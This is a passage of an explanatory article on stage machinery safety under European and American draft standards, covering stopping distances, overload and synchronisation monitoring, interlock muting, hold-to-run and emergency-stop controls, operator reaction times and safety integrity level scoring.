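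The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but a descending load can speed up before the brake grips. If the load in ESTA's 340 kg example accelerated at 1 metre per second squared throughout the 0.2-second delay, it would need 0.51 metres to stop instead of 0.39. ESTA therefore requires designers to consider the springiness of the ropes and how the hoist behaves loaded and unloaded, in both directions, at maximum and minimum speed.

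The manufacturer has to supply the actual delay and deceleration. CEN requires figures for the worst-case travel beyond each limit, and the reaction times must include both electrical and mechanical delays. At 0.914 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 9 centimetres of travel.

The switch also has to stay open while the batten passes it. If the batten tripped a short lever and kept moving, the contacts could close again and the control system would register a normal circuit. When a switch is meant to stop the hoist, ESTA requires its lever to stay in the struck position, so the part that strikes the lever must be at least as long as the stopping distance.

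### Too fast, too heavy or too light

Travel limits do not stop a batten that moves too fast or catches on something while at a permitted height. CEN's draft adds safety functions for these cases, some with fixed thresholds. The American hoist draft requires protection against uncontrolled speed but gives no figure, and it leaves the need for additional sensors to the risk assessment.

CEN requires a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, when a machine exceeds 1.25 times its rated speed. In its example, a chain hoist flies a performer at up to 0.4 metres per second, so the threshold is 0.5 metres per second. If the motor loses torque while the brake is open, the performer starts to fall. The hoist then has to cut the power and let the brake act, because a controlled stop would rely on the failed motor.

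The speed threshold depends on what the machine can do, which may be far more than a scene requires. If an operator enters 0.9 metres per second instead of 0.09, the 340 kg hoist will move ten times too fast without exceeding its rated speed. For this reason, robots that work close to people often have speed limits below their maximum.

CEN requires a machine to stop when the load exceeds 1.2 times its load limit, which would be 408 kg for a 340 kg hoist. The operator may then move a hoist in the direction that reduces the load, if that is safe. Stage lifts and lighting bridges that people can walk on must not move at all while overloaded.

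An overload sensor can also detect a snag. In another of CEN's examples, a studio lighting hoist catches on scenery or cables as it rises, and the force on it increases until the overload protection stops the hoist. This protection works much less well against snags when the load is light. With only 50 kg on it, the 340 kg hoist can pull on an obstruction with a further 358 kg, or about 3,500 N, before it reaches the threshold, which is enough to topple scenery or badly injure a person.

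CEN's solution is load profile monitoring. The operator programs the expected load, and the machine stops if the measured load departs from it. For lifting machinery above the stage, CEN recommends this function less strongly than basic overload protection. Monitoring needs careful tuning because acceleration changes the force that a load cell measures. Slowing a descending load at 2 metres per second squared adds about 20% to the force on the ropes, so a fully loaded hoist could trip its overload protection during an ordinary stop unless the system allows for the acceleration.

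Too little load can also indicate a problem. When a descending batten lands on a piece of scenery, the scenery takes the weight and the ropes go slack. If the drum keeps turning and the scenery then gives way, the batten falls until the ropes snatch tight. CEN requires the hoist to stop when slack could be hazardous, and allows the operator to clear the problem by reversing the hoist where that is safe. It also requires the hoist to stop when a rope winds onto the drum incorrectly, for example by crossing a groove, if that could be hazardous. A badly wound rope also puts the batten at a different height from the one the encoder indicates.

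### Departing from the planned path

A hoist can be in the wrong place even when it is within its limits on height, speed and load. CEN's protection against position deviation stops a machine that strays too far from its intended path or target. If a backdrop is meant to descend at 1 metre per second and its motor jams, it will be 5 centimetres behind after a twentieth of a second. A hoist with a 5-centimetre tolerance would trip then, long before it reached any travel limit. The manufacturer has to state the largest position error that can occur in normal travel. A companion function stops a machine whose speed strays too far from the intended speed.

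CEN highly recommends travel limits and overload protection for all six of its classes of lifting machinery above the stage. It also highly recommends protection against overspeed and deviation for the four classes where people are in the danger area or hang from the machine. In the other two classes, hoists move slowly and nobody should be underneath.

Deviation protection detects when a machine fails to follow its instructions, but it does not detect bad instructions, such as a wrong cue that a hoist follows exactly. In a theatre, rehearsal should expose that error, but a learned controller sets new targets as it runs. Comparing the machine's motion with those targets will still catch a jammed motor. It will not catch a badly chosen movement unless the designer independently specifies where the machine may go.

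### Why one fault stops the whole group

Several hoists often lift one object. In CEN's example, three winches raise a shared load at up to 1.2 metres per second with actors underneath. If one winch stops and the others continue, the load tilts, and scenery may slide off it or swing into something. The weight also shifts between the winches, and some may carry much more than their share.

Stopping all three winches limits the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose one winch stops dead while the others need the 0.60 metres in the table to stop. If the lifting points are 6 metres apart, the load tilts by about 6 degrees. If the other winches had continued for a full second, the height difference would have been 1.2 metres and the tilt about 12 degrees. A gentler stop increases the tilt, because the working winches would need 0.96 metres to stop at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared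 instead of 2. CEN therefore defines a separate tolerance for the difference in position during and after a failure, and asks for the reaction time and deceleration of both the failed machine and the rest of the group.

According to ESTA, the control system can detect the problem by comparing encoder readings, comparing the loads on the hoists or using a tilt sensor on the object. For most shared loads, CEN accepts either synchronisation monitoring or overload protection, but it highly recommends synchronisation monitoring when people hang from the load.

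The group must also stop when one hoist is not taking part in the move. CEN's example includes an operator who forgets to select one of the winches, and ESTA requires the whole group to stop and stay stopped if anyone disconnects or switches off one of its hoists. A hoist that is switched off may report no fault, but its end of the load stays where it is while the other end rises.

Hoists that merely move at the same time do not need this rule. In 2012 PLASA exempted groups whose movements were unrelated, and CEN lets such machines stop individually. Stopping every machine can leave otherwise harmless scenery in somebody's way, and it puts the force of many simultaneous stops on the building. CEN also allows machines to run independently but all stop when a safety function on one of them is triggered. Whenever a whole group stops, the system has to show which machine caused it, so that the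 crew does not have to search for the fault while a load hangs at an angle over the stage.

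## Interlocks between machines, and the rules for overriding them

Travel limits keep each stage machine within its own range, but these ranges overlap, so a wagon can follow its cue, stay within its limits and still fall into the hole above a lowered lift. An interlock prevents this by making a machine's motion depend on the state of something else, such as another machine, a door or a barrier. ESTA defines an interlock device as a switch, sensor or interconnected logic system that permits or prevents motion. Some conditions matter only when the machine starts, while others must be met throughout the movement, and the machine has to stop if they no longer are.

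### Wired conditions and rules for one show

The simplest interlock is a door switch wired into the circuit that lets power reach a lift's motor. When the door opens, the switch's contacts separate and the lift cannot run, even if the show computer commands it to. Someone would have to rewire the circuit to change this rule.

Other interlocks are software rules, which according to ESTA may be written into the controller for each show. One of ESTA's examples is a position sensor on a wagon that limits how far battens can travel while scenery stands beneath them. The next production will have different scenery and need a different rule. Permanent parts of the building can have permanent interlocks. For example, a tilt sensor on a ceiling shell (hinged panels that reflect sound over an orchestra) can keep the crew from lowering nearby battens onto the shell.

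An interlock rule written for one show works only if somebody anticipated the conflict and entered the right numbers. If the same person programs the cues and writes the rules, one wrong measurement of the set can make both the cues and the rules wrong. ESTA nevertheless allows interlocks to serve as safety functions, and whether they need safety-rated inputs depends on the risk assessment.

The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of machines. Fifty machines form 1,225 pairs, and although most can never meet, somebody has to work out which ones can. In a scripted show, the crew can concentrate on the pairs that the cues bring close together. A learned controller that chose its own movements might bring together any pair that can physically meet, so the designer would have to cover all those pairs in advance.

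CEN's draft requires the control system to prevent hazardous collisions between machines that share a path. It covers collisions involving their loads only where the designer can probably predict them. An interlock cannot account for a machine whose position it does not receive, and the draft warns that other measures may be necessary where several control systems, or a mixture of automatic and manual control, move the machines.

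### Doors, wagons and open pits

A stage lift that runs past openings in a wall needs doors on them, since people could fall through or put an arm in the platform's path. Under CEN's draft, the lift cannot start until all the shaft doors are closed and locked. The doors can open only when the lift is stationary and its platform is within 0.2 metres of the landing.

Suppose the lift arrives from below with a piece of scenery. The drive stops it, a sensor confirms that the platform is close enough to the landing, and the door lock releases. Once a stagehand opens the door, the door switch prevents the lift from moving. The lift can leave only after the stagehand closes the door and the lock engages again. If somebody forces a door while the lift is moving, every machine in the guarded area has to stop.

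The lock must also be unable to engage while the door is open. Otherwise the bolt could extend without securing the door, its sensor would register "locked", and the lift could start with the door open.

A locked door can also be a hazard if it blocks an escape route. CEN therefore allows a manual or automatic release in an emergency, but a person who uses it may open the door onto an empty shaft. The designer has to weigh the risk of a fall against the risk of trapping someone.

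Wagons and lifts must each be interlocked against the other. A wagon may roll onto or off a lift only when the lift is stopped at the appropriate floor level. The lift may leave floor level only if it carries no wagon, or if the wagon is completely on the platform and secured against falling off. CEN also allows two neighbouring lifts with a wagon standing across them to move as a synchronised group. The interlock therefore needs some logic, because a single switch that detected the wagon would give the same signal for this safe movement as for a dangerous one.

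An interlock also has to act early enough for the machine to stop in time. CEN requires a wagon to stop before it reaches the edge of an open pit. Suppose a wagon carrying actors moves at 1 metre per second, starts to slow 0.2 seconds after the interlock trips, and decelerates gently at 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2 metres to stop, so a sensor at the edge would trip the interlock too late.

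A lift leaves a pit in the floor as it descends. If a temporary barrier is needed to keep people from falling in, the lift may not go more than 0.4 metres below the surrounding floor until the barrier is in place. At 0.15 metres per second, the lift reaches that depth in less than three seconds, so it will stop there unless the crew has put the barrier up beforehand.

### When the scene needs the barrier gone

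Safety regulations require employers to prevent falls into orchestra pits and open lifts, but offer little guidance suited to theatres, according to ESTA's *Standard for the Prevention of Falls from Theatrical Stages* (2018). ESTA's *BSR E1.46 Fall Protection Project Started* (2012) recommends an ordinary guard rail as a good way to prevent falls, but notes that not every method suits every theatrical environment at all times. If a chorus has to dance up to the edge of an open grave, for example, a rail may ruin the scene because it stands between the dancers and the audience.

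CEN's draft says the barrier interlock may "be temporarily muted or be absent" during performances and rehearsals. Muting means that the safety-related part of the control system temporarily suspends a safety function. Because the show computer must not affect safety devices, a cue should not be able to mute an interlock by itself. The same separation matters for software agents that might have access to safety settings.

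The American hoist draft has a comparable rule for overriding interlocks, but the two drafts allow it for different reasons.

| | European draft | American hoist draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Tests and special scenic situations | Tests and overcoming a fault |
| Protection in the meantime | Safe conditions by other means | None specified in the interlock rule |
| Information for the operator | An indication that muting is active | The status of the interlock |
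| How the override ends | After a set time, a restart or a change of user | When somebody removes or deactivates the override device |

CEN's three ways of ending a mute guard against people forgetting it in different situations. The time limit covers an operator who mutes the barrier interlock for one scene and then gets busy with the next. The reset on restart prevents a mute set on Tuesday from still being active on Wednesday. The reset on a change of user prevents a relief operator from unknowingly taking over a machine with a safeguard muted.

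ESTA requires override devices to be "inherently temporary", so that normal operation returns once someone removes or deactivates them. A key switch that springs back when the technician lets go would meet this requirement. A wire across two terminals would not, because the machine would run normally with it in place and nobody would have a reason to remove it. The rule sets no time limit, though, and a technician could tape the key switch in position.

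ESTA does not list artistic use as a reason for an override. When a software rule is written for one show, the crew may not need an override, because they can rewrite the rule to permit the movement. The movement then happens without the warning light or timer that an override would have.

The European time limit has its own weakness, because the draft sets no maximum length for the period. Five minutes might cover one scene, but four hours would cover the whole evening and protect very little. If the period ends while the lift is three metres down, the reactivated interlock can stop the lift but cannot close the pit.

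### What protects people during muting

CEN's draft says that muting must not expose anybody to a hazardous situation, and that organisational measures should not be the primary protection. These requirements are hard to meet together when dancers perform beside an open pit, because much of the remaining protection is organisational: rehearsal, marks on the floor, and a stage manager who can withhold the cue. Where guards are impracticable, CEN lists other measures, including clearance, a complete view of the travel area and hold-to-run controls. The last two help an operator stop the lift before it crushes somebody, but they do much less to protect a dancer who steps backwards into the pit.

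In the draft, protection against falls and access to dangerous moving areas is "highly recommended" for lifts that move with nobody in the hazard zone, but only "recommended" for lifts that carry performers or move with people nearby. The designer should record a reason for leaving out a highly recommended function, but doesn't need to for a recommended one. The advice is weaker where more people are exposed, presumably because scenes need those lifts to be free of barriers.

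CEN also excludes muting from its definition of normal operation. A production that mutes a barrier interlock at every performance is therefore outside normal operation each time, even if everyone on stage is used to the movement.

Rehearsal protects performers by teaching them where and when the pit will open, but it is less reliable when something changes. ESTA's guidance on risk assessment includes the question of what happens if actors are late to their positions and rush onstage. An active interlock would hold the lift near floor level if a barrier were missing, but when the interlock is muted, the lift goes down on cue and somebody has to notice the late actor. Rehearsal would be an even weaker justification for muting if a learned controller chose when to lower the lift.

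### How often people bypass interlocks

Muting is an authorised override, but people also disable safeguards without authority. The most detailed figures come from German factories. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a survey of safety experts with an investigation of tampering on about 200 machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported results from 940 questionnaires. The experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23%.

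*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) cites the German finding that 54% of the tampering in the investigated cases took place at movable guards with a position switch or lock, the same kind of device that protects a lift door. A photograph in IFA's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) shows a very simple method, a substitute actuator fitted to a door switch. The actuator is a spare copy of the part that normally sits on the door, so the switch registers a closed door even when the door is open.

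A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Movable guards were again the worst affected. 45.4% of respondents said workers defeated them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats.

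The lower overall figure does not show that the problem has shrunk, because the 2006 survey counted protective devices in metalworking, while the later one counted machines across many industries. For wood and metalworking alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Both surveys relied on estimates rather than inspections of randomly chosen machines. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, which may have attracted people particularly interested in the subject.

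Workers usually defeat a safeguard because it gets in the way of a task. In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks where this happens most, followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). People doing these jobs often need to see the machine move, so they have a reason to disable the guard if the manufacturer provides no safe mode for this. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had special operating modes that nobody could use without tampering, and that operators greatly underestimated how much danger the tampering added.

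Manufacturers' own staff also defeat safeguards. More than a fifth of DGUV's respondents had seen them do it, and some reported that machines had arrived with substitute actuators. Half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the practice. Where managers tolerated it, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may well raise the risk, but the survey cannot prove it, because the same people answered both questions and the lower figure may include companies where nobody defeats safeguards.

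An earlier review by Haghighi and colleagues identified 72 possible incentives for bypassing safeguards, ranging from ergonomics and productivity to corporate climate. Their 2020 paper tested a tool for finding such incentives on 18 machines in four Quebec plants. The five safety practitioners who used it rated their overall satisfaction at 82%, which suggests that the tool is usable but not that it reduces bypassing. The paper's suggested remedies include special control modes and hold-to-run or enabling devices, which let a worker do the task without disabling the guard.

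These findings support providing an official override, because a technician who can mute a barrier interlock for a test, with a warning light and a timer, has less need to jam the switch. However, none of the studies measured whether authorised muting reduces unauthorised bypassing, and none covered theatres.

The factory evidence also suggests a risk for learned controllers. In the studies that Haghighi and colleagues reviewed, disruption to work and production is among the most common reasons for bypassing. If a learned controller often commanded movements that an interlock blocked, the machine would keep stopping, and the people responsible for its output would have a reason to disable the interlock.

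## Operator-held controls and emergency stops

Limits and interlocks respond only to conditions their sensors can detect. A batten may descend at the right speed, with every interlock satisfied, towards a dancer standing on the wrong mark. Somebody has to see the dancer and stop the batten, so the codes keep a person in the control circuit even when a computer runs the movement.

### Holding the control through a cue

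A hold-to-run control, or deadman, allows motion only while a person holds it. On a simple hoist, this is the "down" button, and the batten stops when the operator lets go. A programmed cue could run without one, because the show computer has all the information it needs after a single press of "go". CEN's draft still allows the movement to continue only while the operator is "actively enabling the control device".

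The rule can also cover programmed delayed starts and movements that another event triggers automatically. If a cue lowers a backdrop and starts a wagon four seconds later, the operator has to hold the control through the delay and until the wagon arrives. A software agent that triggered the wagon through the same system could choose when to start it, but the wagon would move only while a person held the control, provided that the control acted on the motor's power and not on a setting the agent could change.

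CEN's draft lists stop on release as "highly recommended" in all 22 of its use cases, which range from slow hoists for setting up equipment to systems that fly performers. The emergency stop is the only other safety function with that rating in every use case.

In one of CEN's worked examples, a chain hoist moves a cluster of loudspeakers at 0.067 metres per second during set-up. Nobody should be underneath, but CEN's draft says to expect that someone will eventually ignore the instructions and walk in. The rigger then stops the hoist by letting go of the button, and the load is moving slowly enough that the person also has a good chance of stepping aside.

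CEN requires the control to have a shroud or similar barrier to prevent accidental operation, such as a dropped script holding the button down. It also requires a key switch or equivalent to prevent unauthorised use. The operator must also be able to watch the area safely from the control position.

### Enabling devices and spotters

In many theatres the operator cannot see the whole stage, because the desk is in the wings or the set blocks the view. An enabling device addresses this problem by adding a second hold-to-run control. The machine moves only while this and the main control are both held. The person holding the enabling device cannot start or steer anything, but can stop the movement by letting go.

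That person is often a second operator, or spotter, who stands where they can see the load. ESTA notes that it could also be a performer. Someone hanging in a harness may be the first to know that a line has twisted or that they are not ready to move. ESTA also mentions pressure mats as an alternative to buttons. A designer could put a mat on an actor's mark and have the hoist stop if the actor steps off it.

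A frightened person may clench a fist instead of opening it, which keeps an ordinary button pressed. A three-position switch stops the machine in either case. It permits motion only while light pressure holds it in the middle position, and a hard squeeze pushes it past the middle. After a hard squeeze, the person has to let go completely and press again before the machine can move, because the switch does not restart it when passing back through the middle. CEN leaves the design of enabling devices to the electrical standard for hoisting machines, EN 60204-32.

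ESTA's draft includes an example risk assessment that shows how much a designer might expect an enabling device to reduce risk. The assessment multiplies the severity of an injury by its probability, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and treats any score of 9 or more as unacceptable. In the example, the operator cannot see the sets at the back of the stage, where a fast-moving pipe could severely injure someone. Severity and probability are both rated 4, which gives a score of 16. The designer then adds an enable switch in a place with a view of those sets. The severity stays at 4, but the probability falls to 1, which gives an acceptable score of 4.

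These scores are judgements, not measurements, and the reduction assumes that the spotter watches throughout and releases the switch in time. The operator still cannot see the back of the stage, so noticing a hazard there depends entirely on the spotter. If two people could both see the load, and each independently missed one hazard in ten, they would both miss only one in a hundred.

CEN similarly gives credit for spotters. It normally assumes that people under a moving load have little chance of avoiding it, but spotters with enabling devices can help justify rating that chance higher. The higher rating can reduce how reliable the machine's safety functions must be. If the spotters then pay less attention than the designer assumed, the hardware may be less reliable than the real risk requires.

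### One station in control, and a limit on machines

A theatre may have a main desk in the wings and a portable panel near the machinery. CEN requires interlocks that stop two control devices from operating the same machine or group at once. Without them, the operator at the desk could see a problem and let go, but the batten would keep moving if a technician was still pressing a button on the panel. If the technician has an enabling device instead of a second control station, the machine runs only while both people hold their controls down.

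A single operator can also have too much to watch. Where that could happen, CEN says the system should limit how many machines move at once, or the designer should add other measures, such as enabling devices for spotters. ESTA requires a stated maximum for every installation, partly so that the operator can watch all the hoists "with adequate attention."

Neither draft gives a number, and speed matters as much as the count. An operator who looks at each of ten moving battens in turn for half a second returns to each one every five seconds. In that time, a batten travelling at 0.25 metres per second moves 1.25 metres, and one at 1.2 metres per second moves 6 metres.

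Too little work can also be a problem. CEN's table of significant hazards includes mental overload and underload, but the entry lists no clause that deals with them. ESTA gives repetitive tasks as a cause of underload, and holding the same button every night while nothing goes wrong is a repetitive task.

### Hoists that start without an operator

Some machines have to move when nobody is at the controls. A fire safety curtain closes off the stage opening in a fire, and an acoustic ceiling may have to move out of the way of the sprinklers. ESTA recommends motion or descent alarms for hoists that may start automatically. Whether a descent alarm is mandatory depends on a risk assessment of the object's speed and mass, how often people use the opening below it, and how exposed they are to being struck.

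A fire curtain follows different rules in everyday use and in an emergency. In everyday use, the operator has to keep pressing the control to close it, unless the curtain has a sensor along its bottom edge that stops or reverses it on contact. In an emergency, gravity closes the curtain without an operator, and the hoist's emergency stop must not prevent it from closing. Releasing a control makes a machine safe only if standstill is the safe state, and during a fire an open curtain is more dangerous than a moving one.

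An alarm also protects people less directly than a held control, because the people under the curtain have to hear it, understand it and get out of the way. ESTA's list of hazards includes noise that interferes with acoustic signals, and such noise is likely during a loud show.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is a control that anyone can operate with a single action to avert or reduce a danger. Unlike a hold-to-run control, which stops the machine when the operator lets go, an emergency stop does nothing until someone operates it.

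| | Hold-to-run control | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The operator, spotter or performer holding it | Anyone who can reach a button |
| What it stops | The machines under that control | Normally everything moving in the affected area |
| Stop category in the European draft | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| If nobody acts | The machine stops or stays still | The machine keeps moving |

CEN requires an emergency stop at each control station unless a risk assessment shows that one nearby is enough. The assessment also determines where else emergency stops are needed. ESTA allows some machinery to be unguarded in rooms that only authorised people can enter, but then requires an emergency stop at the entrance on every level.

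The emergency stop button normally stops all moving equipment in the affected area, even if the machines belong to different installations. A stagehand who sees someone trapped may not know which machine trapped them, and should not have to find out first. CEN allows separate emergency stop systems where a risk assessment supports them.

The designer chooses between a category 0 stop, which causes a jolt, and a category 1 stop, which relies on the drive, based on the risk assessment and the needs of the machine. CEN does not offer category 2, which would leave the motor powered even though a drive fault might have caused the emergency.

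An older machinery guide from NIST, the US government's standards institute, requires an emergency stop command to remain in force until someone specifically overrides it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Otherwise, someone who pulled the button back out to check whether it had worked could set the load moving over an injured person.

ESTA requires testing the emergency stop with the full rated load moving at maximum speed, both up and down. Its sample inspection list includes a check that the button disconnects the motor's power and not just the control circuit. If a contactor had welded shut, a button that interrupted only the control circuit might not stop the motor.

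An emergency stop acts only after somebody has noticed the danger, reached a button and pressed it. CEN's examples of hazards include a stop that comes too late and buttons too far from the moving load. CEN also states that an emergency stop does not count as a way to prevent unexpected starts. A technician who presses the button and climbs into the machinery depends on nobody else resetting it. ESTA therefore requires a disconnecting switch near the machine that the technician can lock in the off position. CEN mentions a deadman control that disconnects the power as another possible way to prevent unintended motion.

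### How far the load moves before anyone reacts

If an alert operator takes 0.7 seconds to see a problem and let go, a load moving at 1.2 metres per second, the top speed of CEN's three winches, travels 0.84 metres before the machine receives the signal to stop. On the assumptions used earlier for stopping distances, the load travels another 0.60 metres before it stops, for a total of 1.44 metres. A descending load that is 3 metres above the stage when the danger becomes visible will therefore stop at 1.56 metres, below the head height of most adults.

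The loudspeaker hoist travels less than 5 centimetres during the same 0.7 seconds. A held control is therefore very effective on slow machines but much less so on fast ones, where the operator has to anticipate the danger and let go early.

Driving experiments suggest that a reaction time of 0.7 seconds is reasonable for someone in active control but optimistic for someone supervising automation. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed a car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers who were steering reacted after 0.69 seconds on average. Those supervising a system that steered for them took 1.27 seconds, and up to 0.3 seconds longer if they were also doing something else.

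| Machine | Speed | Travel in 0.7 s | Travel in 1.27 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker hoist | 0.067 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.09 m |
| ESTA's two-line hoist | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.32 m |
| ESTA's 340 kg hoist | 0.914 m/s | 0.64 m | 1.16 m |
| CEN's three winches | 1.2 m/s | 0.84 m | 1.52 m |
| CEN's performer winches | 2 m/s | 1.40 m | 2.54 m |

### People who supervise automation

A more recent experiment helps to explain the delay. For *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each made four drives of about nine minutes through a town, two in daylight and two after dark. In each pair, they drove the car themselves once and supervised it once while it kept its lane and speed. The researchers told them that the system could not respond to hazards, and tracked their eye movements.

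The supervisors generally looked at the hazards as early as the manual drivers did, but acted later. In the three situations that required action, the average delay was between 0.64 and 1.05 seconds. When a pedestrian approached from the left and crossed, manual drivers acted 0.58 seconds before the hazard fully developed, while supervisors acted 0.39 seconds after. The manual drivers slowed down in case the pedestrian stepped out, but the supervisors tended to wait until it happened. If a stage operator waited in the same way to see whether a dancer would move on, the load, travelling at 1.2 metres per second, would move roughly another metre.

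Theatres are often dark, so the lighting results matter too. Lee and colleagues found that darkness made drivers slower to look at a pedestrian approaching from the left, by 0.64 seconds when the pedestrian stopped at the kerb. It did not have this effect for the other hazards, and it did not significantly delay braking or steering. But the simulation included streetlights and headlights, so the results may not apply to a blackout on stage.

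Stage operators are likely to do better than these drivers, who had their hands off the wheel, because a stage operator is already holding the control that stops the machine. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which people reacted faster to silent automation failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. Experience may also help. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, drivers who know a system's limits and are used to it can brake about as quickly as manual drivers.

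Letting go of a button is also much simpler than taking over control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites a finding that drivers reacted fastest when the car gave them three seconds' warning, but most safely when it gave them seven. Seven seconds would take up most of the ten-second backdrop cue described at the start. A stage operator does not need that time, because they can release the button without planning how to move the load afterwards.

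Other evidence suggests that stage operators could do worse. The simulator presented an event about once a minute, while an operator may go for months without needing to let go. In a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, also cited by Lee and colleagues, drivers' ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more under automation than in manual driving. *Mind the road* (2025) found a smaller effect. Responses slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving, but neither time nor automation had a significant effect by itself.

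*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a general pattern in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures. It also cites a study suggesting that automation may handle failures better than people when time is short. That supports leaving overspeed and overtravel to automatic safeguards and relying on the operator for dangers that no sensor covers.

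A learned controller would make the operator's task harder. There would be no rehearsed movement to compare against, so an unfamiliar path would no longer be a sign that something was wrong. The operator would have to judge where the load was heading, which is closer to what the drivers in the simulator had to do.

### Holding on without paying attention

Defenders of hold-to-run controls can reply that slow reactions matter less than an operator's failure to react at all. If the operator faints, walks away or drops the control, the machine stops, whereas an emergency stop works only if somebody presses it. This is a strong argument for hold-to-run controls, but it covers only operators who let go. An operator who is daydreaming or watching the wrong part of the stage can still hold the button down.

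*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka et al., 2026) reviews early studies of deadman pedals and of devices that prompt the driver to respond at intervals. Drivers can learn to use these devices so automatically that they keep operating them correctly even when their attention has declined.

Bosch and colleagues also tested 14 professional drivers in a train simulator. The simulator controlled the speed, so they only had to operate the dead man's handle, monitor the speed and sound the horn when they saw orange cubes beside the track. They drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task and then drove for another 15 minutes. Their average sleepiness rose from 3.21 to 5.50 on a nine-point scale. The researchers expected them to miss more reminders from the handle, but the average number missed hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.43.

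The result is weak evidence for the argument that a held control does not detect a tired operator. None of the study's statistical tests was significant, and the drivers reacted to the cubes faster on average in the second drive, so they may have felt sleepy but still been attentive. Bosch and colleagues recommend that future monitoring systems focus on heart rate variability and breathing, which changed in the expected direction both in the simulator and in a smaller trial with six drivers on a real train.

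## How much reliability each safety function needs

Any safeguard can fail, and making failures rarer costs money. The designer therefore has to decide which safeguards each machine needs and how reliable each must be. According to Lichter, who chaired the task group for the control section of EN 17206 and works for a maker of control systems, these decisions depend on how the theatre uses the machine. Lichter describes a common belief that a stage machine needs every safety function at the highest level, and rejects it for this reason.

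### Six use cases for hoists

CEN's draft divides lifting machinery above the stage into six use cases.

| Use case | People at risk | Load | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC1 | Nobody in the danger area; below 0.2 m/s | Each hoist's share is known | Raising loudspeakers during set-up |
| UC2 | Nobody in the danger area; below 0.2 m/s | Each hoist's share is uncertain | Raising a long truss on four hoists |
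| UC3 | People in the danger area | One machine carries it | Lowering a backdrop during a scene |
| UC4 | People in the danger area | Several machines share it | Moving a large set piece over actors |
| UC5 | A person hangs from the machine | One machine carries it | Lifting a performer on a single hoist |
| UC6 | A person hangs from the machine | Several machines share it | Flying a performer in three dimensions |

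In UC1, engineers can calculate how much each hoist carries. For example, two hoists holding an evenly loaded truss carry half each. A load on three or more hoists belongs in UC2 because the shares depend on small differences in rope length, much as a four-legged table on an uneven floor may rest on only three legs.

A slow hoist moves from use case 1 (UC1) to UC3 when an actor has to stand beneath the moving load. CEN highly recommends more safety functions when more people are at risk, with six for UC1 and thirteen for UC6. If a hoist's load limit differs between use cases, the manufacturer has to mark the limit for each one.

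The scheme's six cases do not cover a hoist that moves at 1 metre per second above an empty stage. It is too fast for UC1 and UC2, and the other four cases assume that people are present, so the designer has to assess such a machine individually.

### Scoring one function at a time

The use case suggests which safety functions to fit. The designer then scores the hazard each function protects against to find out how reliable that function must be. CEN takes its main scoring method from EN 62061, a general standard for safety-related machine controls. The result is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 3. A SIL applies to a single safety function, so specifying "a SIL 3 control system" makes little sense.

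The designer gives the hazard four scores:

- Severity runs from 1 for an injury that needs first aid to 4 for death or the loss of an eye or arm. A broken limb scores 3.
- Frequency runs from 2, for exposure less than once a year, to 5, for exposure at least once a day. The designer may usually lower it by one if each exposure lasts less than ten minutes.
- Probability, from 1 to 5, is the likelihood of the hazardous event. The default is 5, and the designer has to document the reasons for choosing less.
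- Avoidance is 1 if people can probably escape harm, 3 if they rarely can and 5 if escape is impossible.

The last three scores add up to the class:

class = frequency + probability + avoidance

The designer then looks up the class and the severity in a matrix.

| Severity | Class 4 | Class 5–7 | Class 8–10 | Class 11–13 | Class 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
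| 3 | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 2 | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 1 | – | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 |

CEN's first worked example is the hold-to-run control on the slow loudspeaker hoist. The severity is 3 because the loudspeakers could seriously injure someone but CEN considers a death unlikely enough to exclude. Riggers use the hoist on most days for less than ten minutes, so the frequency is 3. CEN keeps the probability at 5 because someone may well walk underneath, and sets avoidance at 1 because that person can probably step aside. The class is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the control needs SIL 1.

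The result is very different for the three winches that move scenery over actors. The function assessed here stops all three winches if they lose synchronisation. A falling or tilting load could kill, so the severity is 4. There is at least one show a day, the set-up changes constantly, and the actors have almost no chance of getting out of the way, so the other three scores are each 5. These add up to a class of 15, which at severity 4 requires SIL 3.

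An orchestra lift that could sever a limb also has a severity of 4, but it runs less than once a fortnight. CEN's scores give it a class of 10 and therefore SIL 2. The matrix never gives less than SIL 2 for a hazard that could kill, however rarely people are exposed to it.

### How much the scores depend on judgement

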